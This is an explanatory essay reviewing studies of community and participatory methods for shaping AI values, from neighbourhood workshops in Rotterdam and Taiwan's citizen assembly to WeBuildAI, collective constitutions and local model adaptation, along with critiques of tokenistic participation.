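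Lombardijen, in the south of Rotterdam, had a stable crime rate, but its residents' sense of safety had fallen since 2018 to one of the lowest in the city. Between March 2024 and June 2025, van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues studied what made people there feel safe or unsafe, and whether AI had any part in it (*Over-Researched and Under-Resourced*, 2026). The team included doctoral researchers in philosophy, law, sociology and computer science.

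Rubbish and greenery were among the things residents cared about most. Housing corporations own the social housing and clean their own complexes, while the municipality cleans public space. But a bicycle left against the wall of a block stands on public ground, so the corporation and the municipality could each say that the other should remove it. The city's scores had shown that people felt unsafe, but a designer who had only those scores might have proposed more cameras.

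Residents had also misunderstood the cameras they already had. Many were disappointed to learn that nobody watches the footage live and sends help, and that the authorities can't use it to punish every kind of nuisance. If a resident had said in a survey that she wanted more cameras, she might have been asking for a service that cameras don't provide.

Many "smart" doorbells film the public street as well as the owner's doorstep, which breaks data protection law, yet the Dutch police routinely ask for the recordings. Some residents and housing corporations disliked the filming but could do little about it while the police accepted it. But one of the team's local contacts mentioned a crime that a recording had helped to solve. A manufacturer that asked customers about their privacy settings would learn nothing about the neighbours or the police.

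Van Iersel and her co-authors began by "giving back" to Rotterdam South. Before they collected any data, they picked up litter, went on patrol with the neighbourhood watch and baked cakes for local events. They could not start with questions because the area had suffered disproportionately from a scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly pursued thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. Residents were also tired of researchers, who had visited often and rarely reported back.

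The researchers then held two workshops, with 12 and 18 residents and students. Participants brought photographs of what they liked and disliked about the neighbourhood, and used ChatGPT to create pictures of an ideal Lombardijen. The pictures looked more like the United States, which gave the researchers a chance to explain what such models learn from. Later, 24 decision-makers from the municipality, the housing corporations and elsewhere joined a further meeting.

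In separate interviews about AI-powered cameras, many residents said they could have taken a stronger ethical position but hadn't bothered, because it would make no difference. This is the most useful finding for anyone planning a survey. Such a person might tick "no strong opinion" on a form, and a designer would assume she didn't mind. An open question could reveal her reason, if she was still willing to answer questionnaires.

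Nearly all the interviewees came from the earlier workshops, the neighbourhood watch or the litter group. People who patrol their streets in the evening may be keener on cameras than their neighbours, and they are probably less resigned than people who never go to meetings. The study therefore can't show how common either attitude is in Lombardijen.

### Looking for AI in the street

In 2024, Taylor, Marres and colleagues (2025), in *Reciprocity Deficits*, went out with local people to find the AI that was already around them. They called each of their five projects an "AI observatory":

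- In Coventry, residents walked along a commuter road that had been adapted for testing self-driving vehicles, and afterwards drew diagrams of what they had noticed.
- In Cambridge, local government staff walked through the city centre to see how AI affected accessibility.
- In Edinburgh, residents walked along Leith Walk, a long street of homes and shops. The researchers also put a large black box on the pavement with questions for passers-by.
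- In London, residents and artists made maps at three sites.
- In Logan, an Australian city, the researchers collected stories and interviews about a trial of deliveries by drone.

Some of these findings would probably not have come up in an online survey. In Cambridge, a notice about AI-enabled cameras was at standing eye level, so a person in a wheelchair couldn't read it. The authority had been transparent by the standards of most guidelines but had still failed to inform some of the people it was filming. In Edinburgh, a woman pointed out that a camera at a bus stop would record an attack on her but wouldn't bring anyone to help. Residents of Lombardijen had been disappointed to learn the same thing.

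In Logan, people's opinions of a drone delivery service changed as the service did. Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered deliveries from local shops. Residents were pleased that a large technology company had chosen their relatively disadvantaged city, and ordered coffee and food by drone. After the trial, Wing turned to bigger partners. Small businesses disappeared from the service, and Coles, a supermarket chain, joined it. One couple who had been enthusiastic customers said this happened almost overnight. Another resident complained that nobody had asked people in Logan whether they wanted drones, and would have preferred spending on public transport and parks.

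As with the microphone in the care home, a repeated survey would have shown that opinion had changed but not why. People had approved partly because the drones brought trade to local shops. The company's switch to bigger partners also affected people who had never ordered anything, since they lived near the shops and the drones flew over them.

Taylor and colleagues say that AI in these streets has a "reciprocity deficit", an idea they take from the writer Jane Jacobs, who argued in the 1960s that streets are safe when the people who use them keep an eye on one another. A shopkeeper who watches the pavement can also be seen from it, and a frightened child can go in and ask her for help. The equipment on Coventry's lampposts monitors people who can't see what it does or speak to anyone about it, and one participant described the cameras as "above our heads, literally".

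The term describes a real complaint, but the evidence for it is fairly loose. Taylor and colleagues don't give the total number of participants. People who join a walk to look for AI are likely to become suspicious of card readers and advertising screens they pass every day. Participants often couldn't tell whether a device used AI. Some of the complaints, such as the one about a road too dangerous to cross in a wheelchair, are older than AI. Many participants were also hopeful. People in London imagined crossings that adapt to pedestrians with poor sight, and a charity worker in Edinburgh praised Google's translation app for helping immigrants find work.

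### Local people as researchers

In Lombardijen, the researchers spent months earning the trust of people who had no reason to give it. For *Making good*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, O'Keeffe (2025) took a quicker route by working with people who were already trusted locally. She studied what 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and the south London district of Brixton understood by "public good" and how they thought AI related to it. Two community researchers in each place recruited the participants, helped design the workshops and shared in the analysis. O'Keeffe recognises their contribution as co-authorship.

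The project set out to recruit people whom AI research usually misses. A third of the participants said they had experienced poverty, and about a quarter said they had a disability. The group wasn't a representative sample, and the project had trouble recruiting men from poorer backgrounds. Over several workshops in late 2024, participants learned about AI and acted out decisions in familiar settings such as a doctor's surgery. At least one participant arrived cynical and rather afraid of AI, but came to see potential in it after hearing from people with ADHD how much it had helped them.

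The place affected which subjects people could discuss. The Belfast group was ready to act out decisions about policing and transport, which the community researchers attributed partly to people in Northern Ireland being closer to those in power. Religion was harder to discuss because some participants, especially Muslims, considered faith an essential part of the public good, while others associated religious institutions with Northern Ireland's sectarian past. Participants stopped discussing religion in the final workshop, when they turned to the effects of AI. O'Keeffe counts this as a weakness of letting participants lead. An interviewer with a fixed list of questions would have asked everyone about religion.

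Of these projects, *Making good* comes closest to a comparison with a survey, because the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed a national sample for the same research programme. Survey respondents valued the efficiency that AI can bring. Workshop participants did too, but mainly because it could give them more time for their families, friends and communities. Most of them opposed uses in healthcare that they thought would replace human care. O'Keeffe concludes that the approval in the survey is probably conditional.

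That may well be true, but the workshops can't confirm it because they involved different people, chosen in a different way, who had spent weeks thinking about the public good before giving their opinions. The next survey could test the idea by asking whether people still want a faster service if it means seeing a nurse less often.

O'Keeffe and her colleagues drew up four expectations and developed them with participants in March 2025. AI should be "pro-social and equitable", "relational and ethical", "future-focused and ambitious", and "responsibly deployed". Nothing in the list shows that it came from Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. Perhaps people in all three places want the same things, or perhaps the researchers, who had to write one list for all three, kept only what the places had in common. An engineer designing a system for Belfast would get more help from the argument about religion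 than from the list.

### From general principles to local ones

*Lost in Translation* began with a general list of concepts and examined how experts in different countries understood them. Its researchers interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and France, by video for about an hour each. They asked the experts to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context", and then to say what the list had left out.

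Several experts described privacy as belonging to families or communities, so a person who shares her own data may expose her relatives. They judged transparency by whether people could question a decision and trust whoever made it. One described farmers who became reluctant to share data because nobody could explain how an AI tool had predicted rain. On fairness, the experts first asked who could use a system at all, since a service that treats its users equally doesn't help a village without electricity. They also wanted to add respect, community and collective well-being to the list of values.

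This shows that people can agree on the word "privacy" and still want different things from a designer, but it is weaker evidence about whole cultures. The researchers asked for cultural differences, so they were likely to hear about them, and they say that the experts don't represent their countries. The clearest statement about privacy contrasts Western individualism with the Māori habit of talking about "us", but the paper credits it to a participant listed under Bangladesh. Some of the other differences may have little to do with culture, since a farmer in Wales would probably also want to know where a forecast came from.

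The interviews weren't fully place-based either. One expert told the researchers over a video call that Ghanaians have different rules about nudity from those that platforms impose, but couldn't take them down the street to see who was unable to read the notice.

*Lost in Translation* uses "translation gaps" for the differences between a general principle's intended meaning and how people in a particular setting understand it. Vernacularization could close some of these gaps. The word comes from the anthropology of human rights, where Sally Engle Merry used it for the way local activists recast international ideas in terms that make sense to the people around them. In AI safety, it means taking a general list of harms and working out with local people what each harm consists of where they live.

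Suppose a company's safety rules forbid a chatbot to reveal or guess a person's religion. In Northern Ireland, the name of somebody's school or street can suggest whether she comes from a Protestant or a Catholic family. A translator could put the rule into perfect Irish, and the chatbot would still mention the school to a stranger. To vernacularize the rule, the company would need people who understand both the safety rules and Belfast, such as O'Keeffe's community researchers. They might proceed as follows:

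1. They explain to residents what the rule is meant to prevent, in this case that a stranger learns which community somebody belongs to and harms her because of it.
2. Residents describe how that happens locally, and mention schools, streets, first names and football shirts.
3. Together they rewrite the category. They may add something that the company left out, split one harm into two, or decide that a harm is more serious there than the company had assumed.
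4. They try the new version on real requests. If the chatbot now refuses to tell a parent which schools are nearby, they revise it again.

In translation, the company has already decided what counts as harm, and local people help only with the wording. Vernacularization also lets them change the category, but only in ways that keep its purpose. If residents wanted the chatbot to help them find out who was Catholic, they would be rejecting the rule, and the company would have to decide whether a local majority may do that.

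The method depends heavily on the people who go between the residents and the company. They can misunderstand the residents, or soften what the residents say so that the company will accept it. The method is also slow, since a list of fifty harms would need many meetings in every place. None of the projects described so far went through all four steps. The experts in *Lost in Translation* explained how general principles change their meaning, but didn't rewrite a safety rule. O'Keeffe's participants worked in the opposite direction, from local experience to general expectations.

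### Views recorded and systems changed

All four projects recorded people's views. Whether anybody then altered a system is a separate question.

| Work | Who took part | Was a system changed? | Comparison with a survey-based design |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Translation* | 14 experts in 10 countries | No, it recorded views | None |
| van Iersel and colleagues | 12 and 18 people in two workshops, then 24 decision-makers | No, by their own account | None |
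| Taylor and colleagues | Small groups in five cities | None reported | None |
| O’Keeffe | 47 people in three places | No, it produced expectations for policymakers and developers | None, although a national survey ran alongside |

Nobody in these projects tested whether a system designed with a community serves it better than one designed from a good survey of the same people. The projects do show that people asked in their own surroundings mention things that a general questionnaire would probably have missed, but a questionnaire written by someone who had spent a week there might have included them.

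Van Iersel and colleagues are unusually frank that their research brought no effective change. One resident told them that their work would become "another report that ends up in a drawer at city hall", and that the money for their salaries would have done more good if spent on the neighbourhood. Some of their public safety proposals were modest, but residents and officials doubted there was money for them. Another resident left a session early, pointing out that the researchers were paid for their time and she wasn't. Van Iersel and her colleagues now think that paying participants should be a basic condition of such work.

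The main difficulty was that the researchers had no power to hand over to residents. They did not own the cameras, employ the street cleaners or write the police's rules on doorbell recordings. They introduced residents to the officials responsible, but expect some of those connections to lapse now that the researchers have left.

At Te Hiku Media, by contrast, people took part in making a system that now exists. Te Hiku is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to the region's *iwi*, or tribes. In 2018 it invited people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and collected about 300 hours of recordings in ten days. Its own team used them to train a program that turns spoken Māori into text, which helps make decades of archived broadcasts by older speakers more accessible.

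The community also has a say in what happens to the recordings. Under the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, Te Hiku treats itself as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner in the ordinary commercial sense. Anyone who wants to use the data must accept a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit, and Te Hiku has turned away companies that wanted to buy the data. This resembles the view of privacy that the experts in *Lost in Translation* described. A grandmother's voice is her own, but the way she speaks also belongs to the people who learned the language from her, and a standard consent form requires only her permission.

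Te Hiku's success doesn't show that place-based workshops produce better values than surveys do. Te Hiku mainly aimed to keep a language in use, and it already had a radio audience, an archive and engineers before it asked people to read phrases aloud. A speech recogniser also makes fewer moral decisions than an assistant that answers people's questions. The licence binds only those who get their data from Te Hiku, so a company can still train a model on Māori speech it finds elsewhere online.

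Te Hiku had the power to refuse, which the researchers in Lombardijen lacked. The municipality could have given residents some of that power before the first workshop, for example by promising not to install any AI-powered camera until they had agreed on its purpose and on who would watch the footage. This would have given the residents who saw no point in having an opinion about cameras a reason to form one.

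## Can values worked out locally guide systems used by millions?

A municipality can make a promise to one neighbourhood about the cameras there, but a company that makes an assistant for care homes might sell the same model to ten thousand of them. Holding three meetings in each home would take ten facilitators about 13 years if each ran one meeting every working day. Long before then, many of the residents who came to the first meetings would have died or moved away, and the company would have replaced the model.

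General chatbots are harder still, because their developers can't list the communities they serve. The same model might answer the daughter at home, a nurse on the ward and a student on another continent within the same second. *The Right to AI* (2025) says that extending participation to a whole country or beyond is complex, and suggests combining local autonomy with standard guidelines. It also warns that people may tire of repeated consultations that change nothing, as the residents of Lombardijen had.

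Designers have tried or proposed five ways of dealing with this. All five still use aggregation, but they differ in what they combine and how much time people get to think and talk beforehand.

### People who build their own voters

412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity that worked with some of the Moral Machine voting researchers, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. On a busy day, each of the charity's dispatchers had to place more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipients came to mind, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped to build an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go. The participants had to weigh giving more food to people in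 greater need (equity) against keeping drives short (efficiency).

The work took a year and went as follows:

1. The researchers chose the factors from earlier interviews with the people involved. These included travel time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation serves, and the weeks since its last donation.
2. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times, and a program fitted a model to the choices.
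3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Most of them then answered more comparisons, so that the program could update the fitted model.
4. These 15 saw how both models handled new cases and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rules.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve with an explanation, and makes the decision.

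Participants had several chances to examine their own views. One volunteer found that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. An employee's written rules favoured poor areas, but her choices in paired comparisons favoured short drives, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. She saw both views and chose the model that favoured short drives, whereas a survey would have recorded only one view, depending on its format. One recipient kept his own rules even though they predicted only 76 per cent of his answers to new comparisons, against 90 per cent for the fitted model. He believed that a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

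The Borda count then merges these models, and the result depends heavily on how much weight each group gets. Nearly all the participants thought that some groups should have more votes than others. On average, their suggestions gave employees 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Since there were three employees and eight representatives of recipient organisations, one employee's model counted about five times as much as one representative's. The people who eat the food had no vote, because Lee and her co-authors thought they knew too little about how the service ran and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the food pantries spoke for them instead.

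The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The dispatchers had given about 5 per cent of the donations to the half of the organisations that received least. The algorithm would have given them about 20 per cent. It would also have sent more food to poorer areas and slightly shortened the median trip, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

This is a good result, but it compares the algorithm with overworked dispatchers. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the donations even more evenly, although it would have ignored need. The researchers didn't test an algorithm written without the participants, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from participation. Participation mostly increased trust, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its employees gave to poverty and income.

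The method lets 23 people influence thousands of decisions because the decisions are all of the same kind. It doesn't extend so easily to other places. The charity was expanding its service to four more cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia. Organisations there that adopted the algorithm would have to accept Pittsburgh's weights or spend a year working out their own. A chatbot's developer would also have trouble listing the relevant factors, since users can ask it about anything.

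### A random sample that deliberates

A government can invite a few hundred citizens at random to deliberate, even though it can't build a model of every citizen. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs did this on 23 March 2024 with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Audrey Tang, then digital minister, presents the assembly as a response to a flood of AI-generated scams. In one, a fake version of Nvidia's chief executive offered investment advice in Mandarin.

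According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation projects, the organisers sent a survey to 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. 447 people met in 44 groups for an afternoon, and 436 of them completed surveys before and after the discussion. Participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go further, according to Tang, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine never had to convince anyone or hear why someone disagreed.

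Ten people may be able to persuade one another in an afternoon, but 44 groups can't talk together, so the organisers still had to combine what the groups produced. The rule about convincing the table also favours ideas that nobody strongly objects to. If nine people at a table wanted strict penalties for platforms and one didn't, the idea might be dropped, while a proposal for better education would pass easily.

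Tang writes that the participants mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation. This is only partly reassuring, because fewer than 1 per cent of the messages led to a valid response, and people who answer a text from the government may differ from their neighbours in ways that age and occupation don't capture. Twelve of the 44 groups also consisted of people who work in digital fields.

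Tang says that new laws had unanimous support in parliament within months and that by 2025 "the scam ads were gone". Other accounts are more modest. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* describes a subject wider than scams, including false information and forged media. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that the participants' views would provide "important references" for its AI policies, which suggests that the assembly's role was advisory. That July, an editorial in the Taipei Times (2024) complained that many fraudulent ads were still running after Meta had promised the ministry to prevent them.

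*Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from DKI APCSS, a security studies institute in Hawaii, reports that scam losses fell by 50 per cent during the first year of Taiwan's Anti-Fraud Initiative. Several government agencies ran the initiative together, using AI to find suspicious bank accounts and giving the public a new way to report scam ads. These measures could have reduced losses considerably even without the assembly. The assembly may have made the new laws easier to pass, but the fall in losses isn't evidence of that.

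Cities can combine assembly-style discussion with a survey that reaches more people. Fontes and Jansen (2025) report in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* that 331 people in Amsterdam completed an online survey about data and AI. Another 30, mostly older residents and representatives of youth organisations, filled in the same survey at workshops where they could revise their answers.

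### Public votes on written principles

A developer can also ask the public to help write the principles that guide a model's training. In 2023, Anthropic tried this with Collective Constitutional AI. The company collected views from about 1,000 Americans and combined them by vote into a public version of the list of principles it used in Constitutional AI. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the two lists had little in common, but adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

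Later exercises have involved more discussion or more people. In the 2024 STELA project, 44 people debated in focus groups what AI systems should and shouldn't do. In 2025, Rose, Kroner Dale and Jusko were collecting views on ten specific uses of AI from around 15,000 people in five countries. They planned an open dataset for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It would draw on far more people than a workshop and include more context than a general list. But a developer who trained an ordinary reward model on the data would again be pooling individual preferences and would face the problems that hidden context causes.

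Using focus groups didn't avoid combining views either, since the researchers merged what the groups had said into one set of rules. One rule was that a system "should not pretend to know the user personally", which is sensible for a chatbot that someone consults once about a parking fine. In the care home, however, the assistant may have reminded the father about his tablets every day for two years, and he might find it cold if it behaved like a stranger. The participants may well have discussed such cases, but the rule leaves them out.

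Peter and Devlin also object that participants in all these projects could only advise. They cite an argument that letting the public help write rules gives large companies some political legitimacy while the companies keep control of their models. A company that adopts one principle out of many can still say it consulted the public.

Developers can fairly reply that they remain responsible for what the model does and can't promise to adopt whatever wins a vote. But they could promise to publish the principles they rejected and their reasons, so that the public could respond. They could also make the principles they accept easier to check. AI Frontiers mentions prototypes in which a model's answer cites the clause of the developer's rules that guided it. If the assistant refused to tell the daughter about a missed dose, she could then see which rule it had applied and complain about that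 rule.

### Local rules within shared limits

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, think that developers should stop looking for one set of values. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they present these views as their own. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. In their view, people who disagree deeply can live together because they share conventions and institutions such as traffic laws, courts and parliaments. They propose an "appropriateness framework" with four principles:

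- **Contextual grounding:** the system receives information about its setting, such as the region, people's social roles, the time of day and local holidays.
- **Community customisation:** communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over some of the decisions.

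These principles address a weakness of general models. If a model can't detect whether it is being used by someone in a quiet library or a group in a casino, its designers have to make it bland enough for the library. An offensive joke may be an acceptable risk for a comedy writers' assistant but not for a company's technical support assistant. Leibo and colleagues suggest that one developer could supply a base model and maintain its main safety guardrails, while others adapt it to particular settings. There is also disagreement about who should set those shared limits.

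Leibo and colleagues argue for the framework but report no test of it. Learning from disapproval would meet the same difficulty as Durkheim's sanctions, because a resident who depends on the staff may not dare to express disapproval of anything. Contextual grounding also requires a lot of personal information. An assistant that knows whom the father trusts has probably listened to many of his conversations. Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend safeguards such as processing data on the device.

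They also take their scepticism about agreement further than they need to, treating even the standards by which people establish facts as contingent norms. But whether two missed tablets could harm the father doesn't depend on the ward's norms, and a designer can believe that and still adopt all four principles.

Peter and Devlin show how local control might work in two invented cases, a chatbot that informs voters before an election and the minor characters in a video game. For the game, they want the communities that the characters represent to train the characters' way of speaking. The communities would do this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and stores only a small correction to it. If W is one of the tables of numbers inside the model, the corrected table is

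W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction needs only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Thousands of communities could therefore each have a correction for the same base model, and the game would apply whichever one suited the character.

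A community would license its correction to the game studio and could withdraw it if members disliked the story, much as Te Hiku controls its recordings. Communities wouldn't have to agree with one another, and a dissatisfied subgroup could train its own version. Peter and Devlin accept that many communities lack the time, money or skills for this. They also warn studios not to assume that adding a correction for "elderly" to one for "working class" represents elderly working-class people, who should take part themselves.

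Peter and Devlin recommend nearly the opposite for the election chatbot, because voters might hear only the side they already supported if every party trained its own version. They want one system that draws on trusted sources and presents a range of reasonable answers. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would design it together, and a central authority could make the decision if they failed to agree. Someone would have to decide which answers count as reasonable, which would matter a great deal to small parties.

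The contrast between the two cases suggests that local rules are suitable when one community's choices don't affect another. Two villages can give their game characters different jokes without affecting each other, but a rule that influences how one village votes can affect both, because they vote in the same election.

Local rules still aggregate judgements, but within the community. If a village trains its correction on all its members' choices, neighbours rather than strangers can outvote people with unusual views. Those people could form a subgroup, but as the clustered agreements on Dutch energy policy showed, people can keep dividing until many groups contain only one person. The village could also use a different rule, such as the training AI Frontiers describes, which rewards a model for replies that people with opposing views find reasonable. On the care-home question, telling a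 nurse would probably do well under this rule and alerting the daughter would do badly, even though 60 per cent of people preferred alerting her.

### Combining whole models

Communities could also contribute complete models, which a developer would combine into one system. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, using models from academic laboratories. They contacted 236 researchers, received 61 models, kept the 32 that did best on a set of test questions, and tried 14 ways of combining them. The best combinations scored 17 per cent higher on average than Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024 with more than twice as many parameters as all 32 together. Feng and colleagues also report that the combined systems did especially well on tests about different cultures and values.

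Only some of the technical results favour local control. The simplest methods send each request to one contributed model, which keeps its distinct behaviour. These methods sometimes did worse as more models were added, because choosing the right one became harder. The three best methods retrained the contributed models, so a community that supplied one might no longer recognise it.

Another method, called greedy soup, starts with the model that has the highest test score and averages its parameters with those of the next-best model, keeping each addition only if the score rises. A village's model might capture how people there prefer to hear bad news, but this method would still drop it if the test had no question about that. Whoever writes the test therefore has much of the power that participation was meant to distribute. Feng and colleagues present the system as a prototype, and research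 laboratories differ from villages, so we don't yet know whether ordinary communities could or would contribute models.

### Reach, revision, context and power

| | Who takes part | Chance to revise views | Sensitivity to context | Power over the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | 23 people for one charity | Good, over several sessions | High, for one kind of decision | Their models vote on each donation, but a dispatcher decides |
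| Taiwan's assembly | 447 people for a whole country | Some, during one afternoon | National rather than local | Advice to a ministry |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 people for a general model | Little, because they mainly voted | Low, because the principles are general | The developer adopted one principle |
| The appropriateness framework | Any community with the means | Good, if the rules keep adapting | High | Considerable within the shared limits |
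| Combined models | Academic laboratories, which supplied the 32 models used | Some, if contributors update their models | Depends on the method and the test | Contributors may withdraw, but the developer chooses the method and the test |

The framework looks best in the table partly because nobody has yet put it into practice. Among the projects that were carried out, the smallest gave participants the most time and influence. Scale may help explain this. A charity can let 23 people shape its only algorithm, but a developer with users worldwide has reason to hesitate before letting 1,000 Americans rewrite its rules.

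However, a designer can use different methods for different questions. For the care-home assistant, the father could decide who hears about his medicine, and each ward could decide when the assistant stays silent. A national assembly could consider whether suppliers may keep recordings, because this affects residents in every home and few could negotiate with a supplier alone. The developer could apply some rules everywhere, such as never allowing the assistant to deny that it is recording.

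One ward's experience can also help other wards without binding them. After the woman with poor eyesight missed her eye drops, the supplier could ask every home whether anyone outside it reminds residents about their medicine, and offer a setting for those that say yes. The other homes would receive a question they might not have thought of, and could answer it for themselves. The supplier would still have to choose a default for homes that never reply, probably by counting the answers from those that do.

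## What if the community is divided, unequal or wrong?

When a care home tells the supplier that it wants the new reminder setting, the supplier records one answer for the home. The supplier can't tell whether the residents agreed, whether the manager filled in the form alone, or whether anybody asked the night staff. Designers who work directly with a community face similar doubts, because they hear only from the particular people who speak for it.

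### Who belongs?

A system can affect people who never use it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems and are affected by them without having a direct relationship to them, and notes that their number grows with the scale of the systems. On the ward, they might include people on the waiting list, who will later live under the rules the present residents make.

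Suppose the residents of one street spend a year working with designers on a system that steers delivery vans away from their school. They discuss safety, noise and the needs of local shops, and everyone is satisfied with the result. The vans now drive past a different school half a mile away. The residents may have been right about their own values, but they left out the people who would be affected by the rerouted traffic.

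Developers often don't involve people they know their system will affect. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI about whom they involve. Twenty-eight per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public. Thirty-two per cent said it affected people who don't use it, but only 11 per cent had involved them. Respondents who expected their system to affect one of these groups weren't significantly more likely to involve that group. The percentages are rough, because most respondents came from a paid research website and their experience with AI was self-reported.

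*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews 80 AI projects that used participatory methods, and in 74 of them project leaders chose the participants. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), those left out are typically the worst off, such as people who read poorly, have no time to look for such opportunities or don't know the right people. A researcher on a social welfare project told the 2023 review's team that children were stakeholders too, but had no say because they couldn't legally make decisions.

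Designers can respond by treating the community's boundary as provisional. They can publish a list of the people they think the system affects, say how it affects them, and let anyone claim a place on it. Not everybody on the list needs the same say. Parents at the other school don't have to help the street's residents decide what they value, but the parents should be able to stop the residents from sending vans their way. A public list corrects honest oversights better than it corrects exclusion, because people who have no time for meetings also have no time to object to a list. Somebody has to find them and probably pay them to take part.

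Surveys have the same difficulty, since somebody chooses the sample and decides how much each group's answers count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which proposes collective decisions throughout AI development, accepts that stakeholders may deserve different weight at different points, then focuses on the technical problem of combining their preferences. But a survey is easier to extend. Once the designers know about the other school, they can send its parents a form that afternoon, whereas a workshop may have room for only twenty people.

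### Taking part without deciding anything

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations present weak or exploitative involvement as participation. They point out that many people already take part in machine learning by doing work for it. For example, someone who picks out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs to prove she is human is labelling data without pay.

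Sloane and her co-authors are also wary of consultation, in which designers invite people to a few short sessions and then make the decisions themselves. When a city requires a workshop before approving a building project, for example, the experts may hold one and ignore what people say. Sloane's team prefers long partnerships that benefit everyone involved, but doubts that a company can easily sustain one.

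Participation can even strengthen the people who already hold power. Birhane and colleagues describe how British colonial administrators in Africa in the 1920s governed through local chiefs and customs, which made it look as if local people took part in governing. They also cite Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power citizens gain. She called participation without redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

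The review of 80 projects suggests that AI projects rarely climb far up this ladder.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

In a care home that worked this way, the residents would choose the assistant's voice, but the supplier would decide that it should listen all day. The count was zero partly because the reviewers searched for papers about designing AI, and a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have produced one.

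A more recent catalogue, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks more encouraging. Of its 131 participatory AI projects, 85 involved participants in formulating the problem and 72 in governance, but only 16 in training the model and 9 in developing it. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and says the catalogue isn't a census. It is therefore evidence that people can take part early, but not of how often they do.

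In companies, management usually decides what a system is for. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* examined guidance from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommend involving stakeholders to rebalance power over decisions. Only 11 per cent of the practitioners surveyed gave a similar reason for involving stakeholders. None of the ten practitioners the researchers interviewed had worked out a system's objectives with its users or other people it affected. One described pressure from management to "get the answers that we want".

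Residents could also persuade the designers and still not get what they want. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. When she and her colleagues learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families, she and a co-worker drafted a letter objecting to helping it. A senior executive more or less told them to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine had noticed an ethical problem and spoken up, as many design methods are meant to encourage, but she didn't control the product.

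Power is also unequal inside the meeting, and Birhane and colleagues warn that talk of a "community" can hide this inequality. A retired headmaster may speak for twenty minutes while a woman with a poor hearing aid says nothing. A good facilitator can ask everyone to write down their views first, or visit the quieter residents in their rooms. These steps would keep the headmaster from dominating the discussion but would not reduce the supplier's power.

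Defenders of collaborative development can accept these criticisms and ask for participants to have more power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) says that people tend to experience participation as tokenistic when it begins after somebody else has fixed the objectives and the data. It therefore recommends that cities involve residents in commissioning and buying AI systems. A care home could similarly let residents help write its contract with the supplier, which could state what the assistant is for, which changes need the residents' consent, and how the home can stop using it. These terms would bind the supplier even if all its staff who attended the meetings later left.

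A supplier may refuse such a contract, and a home with only one bidder can't insist. Birhane and her co-authors add that participation organised by private companies can't replace democratic government, in which decision-makers are accountable to citizens with rights. If suppliers won't give residents a say, a legislature may have to require them to.

Some practitioners defend weaker participation. One interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* said that "participatory" often meant two hours, but that this was "better than nothing". That is true if the two hours improve the system and nobody exaggerates what happened in them. But residents might have been better off without the meeting if the company later answers a complaint by saying that it consulted them.

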